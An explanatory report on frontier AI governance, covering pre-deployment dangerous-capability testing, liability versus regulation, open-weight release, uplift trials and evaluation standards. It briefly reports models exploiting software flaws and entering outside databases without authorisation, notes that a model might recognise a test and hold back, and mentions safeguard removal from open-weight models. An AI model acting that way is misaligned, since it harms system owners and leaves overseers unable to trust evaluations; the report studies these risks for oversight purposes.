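# Pre-deployment testing for extreme AI risks, and liability for AI harms

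## Testing before release, liability after harm, and rules on use

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single one can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer. Because the same abilities can contribute to harm on a very large scale, governments and AI developers rely on three main instruments. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it to customers or the public. Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for a harm pay the people who suffered it. Damages are due only after someone is harmed, but the prospect of paying them can change a company's behaviour much earlier. Rules on use set out who may use AI for particular applications, such as medical advice or driving, and on what conditions.

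### The harms at issue

There is no agreed threshold for extreme harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggested tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order. The American state bills compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, use far lower thresholds and define a catastrophe as starting at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

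One of the three dangers that dominate the discussion is help with biological or chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that general-purpose models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

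Large cyberattacks are another danger, and the evidence for them is more direct. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent (a model that pursues a goal with tools and little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

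The remaining danger is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), described models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation. Such an intrusion uses some of the abilities that loss of control would require, but it is not full loss of control if people can detect and stop it.

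Liability for harm involving a model depends a good deal on whether someone misused it. If a terrorist or a criminal did, the developer will argue that this person is responsible. If the model caused harm that nobody asked for, there may be no human wrongdoer for the developer to blame.

### One model, from training to a customer's product

Suppose a company trains a model, and a software firm later builds a laboratory assistant on it for drug manufacturers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the company that trains the model the developer, the firm that adapts it the deployer, and the drug manufacturer the user. A fourth party, the recipient, experiences the result but had no part in producing it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, instead calls the party that develops an AI system the "provider" and the paper's user the "deployer".

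During training, the developer has almost all the power to prevent harm. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, test smaller models for early warnings, run further tests at intervals, and delay or stop the run if the results are bad enough. It can also protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, from theft. A lawsuit is unlikely at this stage because the model has not yet affected anyone outside the company.

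A developer's own staff start using a model before its release, often to write code or do research. "Pre-deployment" means before release to outsiders, so a pre-deployment test may take place after the model has been in use inside the company for some time. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that internal use might need its own prior evaluation, for example of whether a model can insert subtle vulnerabilities into code. Outsiders know little about internal systems, as Bengio and colleagues note, and can do little to prevent harm from them. Deciding whom to sue is simple, though, because the developer is also the deployer and the user. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding participating developers from tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) when users misuse their models, but would still leave those developers liable for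 harm from their own use.

Most commercial releases are hosted, meaning that the model stays on servers the developer controls and customers reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. The developer can filter requests, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and widen access in steps. A user who does harm on purpose is the obvious defendant, but may be impossible to trace or unable to pay, so a victim may argue instead that the developer took too little care. It is unsettled how far courts will accept this argument. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes "a general aversion" to holding makers of general-purpose systems with substantial lawful uses liable for what others do with them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats California's case against OpenAI as a test of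 whether existing laws written for human conduct can deal with breaches by AI models after they occur.

Once the software firm has built its laboratory assistant, knowledge of the system and control over it are divided among three companies. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not what the drug manufacturer will do with it. The software firm chooses the instructions, the tools and perhaps some further training, but often has less technical skill than the developer. The manufacturer understands its own work best but may never hear of a weakness that the developer found months earlier. Reed and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps: companies keep what they know about risks confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several suppliers' components interact. Agents make the problem worse because they choose how to pursue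 the goal the user sets.

All three companies are therefore possible defendants, and legislators have begun to divide responsibility among them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out how the EU AI Act gives separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to the makers of defective components and software. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and add duties for the others in proportion to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems sensible in principle, but a regulator or court would have to establish what each party knew, and confidentiality between suppliers makes that hard.

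### What changes when the weights are public

A developer can also publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews the usual steps of risk management and finds that most of those after release depend on the developer's continuing control of the model.

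| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Detecting misuse | The developer can monitor traffic | The developer cannot see private use |
| Stopping an abuser | The developer can close the account | The developer has no account to close |
| Repairing a flaw | One update reaches every customer | Each operator decides whether to install it |
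| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible once copies are in circulation |

Safeguards trained into the model last somewhat longer than external filters, but further training can remove them too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified to disable safeguards, and concludes that resistance to tampering can at best make removing safeguards laborious. The largest models, however, need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

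Tse and colleagues begin with the benefits of openness. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and communities can adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect. The disagreement is over what to do when a particular model is dangerous. Tse and colleagues would set the warning threshold for an open model at a lower level of ability than for a hosted one, because no control applied after release can make up for a mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes degrees of access and states that, as a last resort, a model that cannot be released safely "must not be released at all".

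After an open release, the developer can do almost nothing more to prevent harm. Prevention falls to the people who modify the model, the companies that host copies and the organisations that run it. A victim can sue any of these who can be found. The developer is easier to find, but a claim against it would have to rest mostly on what it knew and did before publication, which makes its pre-release tests unusually important. The problem also affects hosted models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, similar abilities will be available without a hosted model's controls after roughly that long.

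### When regulation works better than liability, and the reverse

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, is the classic account of how to choose between these instruments. It treats liability and regulation as ways of getting people to take care. Regulation here covers any requirement that applies whether or not harm occurs, including mandatory testing and rules on use. Which works better depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

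Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the argument a mathematical form. A firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society would like the firm to minimise *x + p(x)h*. But if the firm has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, it minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, the firm has only $1 billion, and there is a 50% chance it would be sued. The firm then expects to pay $500 million if an accident happens, a twentieth of the harm, so it spends too little on precautions. A regulator can require more, but in the model it cannot distinguish between firms by how much harm they could cause (*h*). It therefore sets a single standard suited to the average firm, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

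For a frontier developer, the knowledge factor mostly favours liability. Ziosi and co-authors observe that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and liability lets them decide how much care to take. But the state knows some things that developers don't, particularly about the people who might misuse a model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives this as a reason for state testing. Shavell extended the model to cases where each side holds part of the information. If firms underestimate the part that only the regulator knows, liability alone leaves their level of care even lower.

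Liability works less well when an injurer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, which is a reason to regulate. Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to frontier AI. Shavell remarked that even large firms are often capable of harm that is great in relation to their assets.

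The chance that those responsible will escape suit also weakens the case for relying on liability, though not equally in every case. Shavell was thinking of pollution and disease, where harm is dispersed or hard to trace to its source. An attack with a modified open-weight model fits that description well. A developer that hosts its model and keeps records of its traffic is easier to connect to a harm, as are the firms in a documented supply chain.

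At first sight, liability costs less to administer than regulation. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* argues that courts examine a firm's conduct only if harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* adds that this saving may be greatest for very unlikely events. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because few companies train such models. The AI Security Institute estimated that its standard tests take one to two weeks and its most intensive ones several weeks. Testing for that long is a small expense compared with the harms in question, but checking every use of every model would cost much more.

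Two factors favor liability and two favor regulation, so neither looks sufficient alone. In Shavell's model, a firm subject to both takes the level of care that the regulator requires or the level that liability would induce, whichever is higher. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without liability, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it. But if firms can pay for too little of the harm, or victims sue too rarely, liability adds nothing to regulation. The case for using both is therefore strongest for serious harms that a developer could pay for and that victims could trace to it. For a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the developer's assets, regulation has to provide most of the incentive to take care.

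### From research proposal to legal duty

Testing for dangerous capabilities began as a voluntary practice. A small team called ARC Evals had already tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves, before either model's wide release, when Shevlane and colleagues published a proposal for systematic testing in May 2023. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing both what models can do and their propensity to do harm, and basing decisions about training, release and security on the results. They also asked policymakers to require outside audits and to write such evaluations into regulation. The British government began building its testing institute that November, and leading AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks,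 their written policies for managing severe risks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Legislators turned parts of this practice into law. The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Bengio and colleagues expected full enforcement of the accompanying code of practice in mid-2026. California adopted a frontier AI law in September 2025, New York in December and Illinois in 2026. All three laws include duties to assess catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework. The US federal government has kept to voluntary agreements, under which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from five large developers before release.

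## How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. A developer uses the results to decide whether to release a new model and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, describes its tests for biological weapons in enough detail to follow the whole process.

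### From a route to harm to a decision

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, how, and with what resources. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, companies usually develop threat models with specialists, using historical data and expert analysis of what models will be able to do (*Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon and would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

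The evaluators then divide the route into steps and look for the ones that stop most people, which the Forum calls bottlenecks. If novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory skills, a model that can only supply textbook knowledge adds little danger, and a test of that knowledge measures the wrong thing. For CB-2 the bottleneck is expert judgement, so Anthropic tests whether the model can replace it. The approach relies on the experts having found the real bottleneck, and an attacker may know a way around it.

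Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose proxy tasks that need similar skills but are safe to carry out. Anthropic's proxies for CB-1 included difficult virology questions, long design problems about obtaining a pathogen, and a test of whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening. In another exercise, it had teams plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how Sequitur Research used a simulated laboratory and three harmless organisms to test how much laboratory work OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone.

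A proxy test can overstate or understate a model's ability. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because the automatic grader may accept designs that would not work biologically and reject some that would.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model scores nothing on a question it refuses, even if it could answer and a determined attacker could get it to do so. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, and gave testers web search and research tools. Even this version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic thought this made no significant difference to its conclusions. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, got access to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards.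 SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) leaves refused questions out of the scores on its knowledge tests. Those scores therefore reflect what the model can answer when it doesn't refuse, which is more than an ordinary user could get from it.

A score also needs a baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and Anthropic's expert baseline was 22%. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. These results compare the models with experts. To find out how much a model would help a novice, evaluators need to compare novices who use it with similar novices who have the internet but no model.

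Finally, the evaluators compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability the developer set in advance. Anthropic first checks whether the model passed the score that counts as notable on each automated test. Mythos 5.1 did so on both long design problems (0.81 and 0.87, against a mark of 0.80) and on the virology questions. On the DNA test, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, short of the ten required even for the "low concern" level. Anthropic's staff then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, CB-1, because it is described in words and no formula converts the scores into a verdict. They judged that Mythos 5.1 might have crossed it, and decided to treat the model as if it had.

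The conclusion on CB-2 was the opposite, mostly because of what human experts reported. The biologists gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means that it offers insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. They found it strong at planning and reviewing the literature but weak at producing new ideas, and some of the doses and yields it gave turned out to be guesses. Users tended to miss the model's mistakes and carry them forward unless they knew how to challenge it.

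### Four kinds of test

Most evaluations combine several designs, which differ a good deal in cost and in the conclusions they support.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | How a model's knowledge compares with that of experts or older models | Answering a question is easier than carrying out a task | Low, since it runs automatically |
| Automated agent task | Whether a model can complete a long task alone | The simulation may be easier or harder than reality | Low per run, but the environment takes skill to build |
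| Expert red-teaming | What skilled people can get from a model, including things nobody planned to test | Few participants, varying judgements, often no control group | Days or weeks of experts' time |
| Randomised uplift trial | How much access to a model changes people's success | Small samples, and results that arrive after newer models | Highest, with many participants over weeks or months |

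The Forum suggests starting with the tests that need the fewest resources. If a new model does worse on every test than an older one that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can usually stop testing. It can also stop if the new model performs about as well as an older one and will have the same safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on this argument. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biology and had several of the same weaknesses, so Anthropic gave it the same rating and similar protections. The comparison depends on the earlier assessment being accurate, and small increases in capability across successive models can add up to a large one.

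Agent tasks give better evidence of what a model can do in practice. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). However, the institute had turned off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

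Red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities, makes better use of human ingenuity but is harder to interpret. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts about Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0 out of 4. With so few reviewers, one person's view can change the result.

In the crop exercise, a more structured version of such a test, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two teams had expertise in plant disease and three did not. The teams with that expertise scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best team without it beat one of the teams with it on every measure. That suggests the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But every team used the model, so the exercise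 could not measure how much difference it made. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people may be poor judges of how they would have managed without it.

### Showing a capability and ruling one out

One success can be enough to show that a model has a capability. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that testers working with GPT-6 Astra found it could discover unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, then write working attacks that used them. Once someone has checked that an attack works, the main question left is how much the human experts contributed.

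A model's failure on these tests is weaker evidence than a success. To conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to assume that its tasks covered every important route to the harm and that its staff got as much out of the model as an attacker would. It also has to assume that nobody will find better prompts or tools after release, and that the model did not recognise the test and hold back.

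METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran into this problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models and on some information from Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, and again said it was uncertain.

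Even if all the other assumptions hold, there is the question of how many attempts are enough. Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* each time it tries a task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, a developer can say that its success rate on that task, under the conditions tested, is probably below about 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). If it fails all 100 attempts, the bound is about 3%. For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. These results don't show that the success rate is zero, and the same bound may not apply to a different task or to a model with better tools.

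Whether 14% is reassuring depends on how often an attacker can try. At a true success rate of 14%, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A person who needs months in a laboratory for each attempt may never make that many, but a cyberattacker could make far more. The quickest run on Zero Energy cost $50. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $5,000, so even a 3% success rate could be worrying.

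By the same arithmetic, 12 successes in 12 attempts give a lower bound of about 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy. The institute can therefore be confident that the model usually succeeds on that network, but the result doesn't show whether real networks are harder.

### What uplift trials have found

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the other resources available to them. The most direct way to measure it is to assign people at random to work with or without the model and compare the two groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated.

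Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it. The success rates are 20% and 10%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/50 + 0.10 × 0.90/50) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval from about −4 to +24 points. The trial is therefore consistent with a model that is slightly unhelpful and with one that more than triples the success rate. A developer can report that the result was inconclusive and that the best single estimate is 10 points. It would be wrong to report that the model gave no uplift just because the interval includes zero.

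Larger trials are more informative. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 7 to 13 points, and the developer could conclude that the model helps with this task. A trial needs roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20%, which means putting roughly 400 novices through weeks of laboratory work.

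*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. About half of the 153 novices could use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, while the control group could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed a series of tasks that together resemble a method for producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the LLM group did, compared with nearly 7% of the control group.

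With so few successes, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. Exploratory analyses also suggested that people with models found it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures. But if a model had made the whole process easy for novices, even a trial of this size would probably have shown it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, which makes sense if the hard part is learning to handle cells and keep samples sterile.

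*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, had a very different result. It compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did the coding tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). This is a large effect, though so few people answered the written questions that the result calls for some caution.

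The most natural explanation for the two trials' different results is that models help much more with knowledge and computer work than with practical skills. If so, a high score on virology questions is poor evidence that a novice could do the corresponding laboratory work. Alternatively, the participants in the laboratory may not have used the models well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* itself suggests that future trials give people more training in how to use them.

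The age of the models also matters. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, well over a year behind those on sale in December 2026, and the computer-based trial used models that were at least ten months old by then. A null result for an old model can't rule out uplift from a much stronger one, but a clear positive result stays informative for longer, since newer models are likely to be at least as helpful unless their safeguards prevent it.

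Developers can run smaller trials closer to release. Anthropic included one on virology procedures in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that card, participants using the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. No participant produced a complete procedure. A developer could conclude that the new model was more helpful but that important obstacles remained. This comparison does not show how much either model helped compared with the internet alone.

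### How two developers use the results

Nine of the twelve safety frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The effect of a threshold depends heavily on what a company does when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks show.

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, and it takes the more cautious option when in doubt. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it, so it used classifiers (programs that check for dangerous exchanges and block them in real time), paid people to report ways around the safeguards, and protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic thought the remaining risk of catastrophe was low but not negligible.

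It then released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 has the stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

CB-2 is more difficult, because Anthropic has to argue that a very capable model falls short of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from the November system card. In a new planning exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has never said what result would count as crossing it. This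 criticism seems fair, because if each model is a little better than the last and no number is decisive, a company can keep concluding "not yet" for too long.

A numerical threshold doesn't remove the problem. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated AI research because AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. METR's main estimate is just under a doubling, but it is uncertain enough that the company could have passed that point.

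Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reason to revise a definition that has proved unclear, but it is then rewriting a standard that it has to meet itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

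Like Anthropic, OpenAI has acted before the evidence was conclusive. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. This approach reverses the usual burden of proof, because safeguards apply until tests give the company good reason to think they are unnecessary.

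OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) concludes that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general instruction.

OpenAI still released the model. Under the framework, a Critical rating requires stronger protection but doesn't forbid release. The company encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated it more strictly, and monitored all its tool use. Before staff could use the model, it had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was also rated Critical for cybersecurity, and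 High for biology and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, the decision to release it depends on how well the safeguards work. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that outside evaluators can help improve safeguards before release. SecureBio received access to an early version on October 26 and found that it refused only 2% of requests for help in evading DNA screening when the separate biological classifiers were turned off. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30 and had an updated version by November 6, which refused every request. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

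## How test methods and reports are being standardised

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own tests for a new model, decide how much effort to put into elicitation, and judge the results against thresholds they wrote themselves, so their reports are hard to compare. Common standards would help, but "standard evaluations" can mean standardising any of five things: the risk scenario, the set of tasks, the elicitation effort, the contents of the report, or the threshold at which a developer has to act.

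| What could be standard | Agreement by late 2026 | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | Broad on categories of harm, little on details | Mostly developers and the experts they consult |
| Task set | Many public tests, but evaluators choose among them | Universities, government institutes, companies |
| Elicitation effort | Shared advice for simple tests, no minimum | Whoever runs the test |
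| Report | Broad on contents, but voluntary in most places | Mostly government institutes |
| Threshold | Very little | Each developer |

### What institutes and companies agree on

Most agreement on risk scenarios is only about broad categories. The EU's code of practice lists four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends separate tests for each. But a category can contain very different scenarios. For example, Anthropic's threat models for novices and for well-resourced teams both concern chemical and biological weapons but need different tests.

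The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted advice for developers on managing misuse risk in its *Guidelines* (2024), and invited comments on the second draft until March 2025. The draft covers deliberate misuse, but not harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it.

Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but warns that many such tests cover only a narrow subject. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't prescribe a particular set of tests, but recommends ones that track broader ability, still distinguish between the best models, and check the same knowledge using several wordings.

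The choice of tasks can change a test's conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On narrow cyber tasks, it was about level with a model from February 2026, a gap of about four months. On another kind of cyber test, it was about level with a model from November 2025, a gap of about seven months.

Proposals agree more on the order of testing. The Forum advises starting with the cheapest tests and reserving "threat simulation", in which people carry out a large part of a simulated attack, for models that those tests cannot clear. Vanschoren also proposes a cheap screen for every general-purpose model, with expensive tests only for those that are capable enough or intended for high-risk uses.

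The main international text on elicitation is *Best Practice* (2026), the first full guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of government institutes representing nine countries and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name at the end of 2025. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to divide the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour, a larger set for adjusting prompts and settings, and a set of unused questions for calculating the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators who tune and score on the same questions may find prompts that happen to suit those questions, and so overestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

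The network wants evaluators to score every model's answers the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when they are trying to find out what each model can do. That seems right, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. However, the guidance sets no minimum for attempts or computation. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, which matters to small organisations that cannot afford the full one.

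Agreement is strongest on how to report results. In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft voluntary guidance for automated tests, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose and run tests, and how to analyse and report the results. Canada's AI Safety Institute makes similar recommendations in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the country's industry department, ISED. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any ties to the developer.

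ISED illustrates why uncertainty matters with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model's score of 87% is not good evidence that the second model is better. A report that gave only the two scores would still encourage readers to rank the models.

Some details would help an attacker, so the post recommends different versions for different readers. The public might get a general description of how a dangerous set of questions was made, while the developer gets the successful attacks so it can fix the weaknesses. This is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves the public less able to check the most worrying results.

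Developers still set their own thresholds. According to the Forum, some frameworks list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses a threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so two developers could follow it exactly, get the same score and make opposite decisions about release.

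The network's guidance also covers only automated tests that already exist, mostly question sets. It leaves out red-teaming, agent tasks, expert assessments and uplift trials, which usually give better evidence about severe harm. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents next. Work on uplift trials is at an early stage. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials and identified shared libraries of tasks as one emerging solution to the problems they face. In November 2026 NIST published a draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI), which is open for comment until February 2027.

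### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and two laboratories test the same model on those tasks. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Laboratory A gives the model a command line, one attempt at each task, and up to 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Laboratory B adds software for analysing code and allows three attempts at each task, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

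To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the tasks are equally hard and that the attempts are independent. The model succeeds in 20% of attempts at Laboratory A. At Laboratory B, the better tools and extra computation raise this to 30%, and the chance that at least one of three attempts works is

1 − (1 − 0.30)³ ≈ 0.66.

Laboratory A therefore reports 20%, well below the threshold, and Laboratory B reports 66%, well above it. A standard report would show why:

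| Field in the report | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same | Same |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
| Tools | Command line | Command line and code-analysis software |
| Token limit per attempt | 10 million | 100 million |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 3 |
| Rule for counting a task as solved | The attempt works | Any attempt works |
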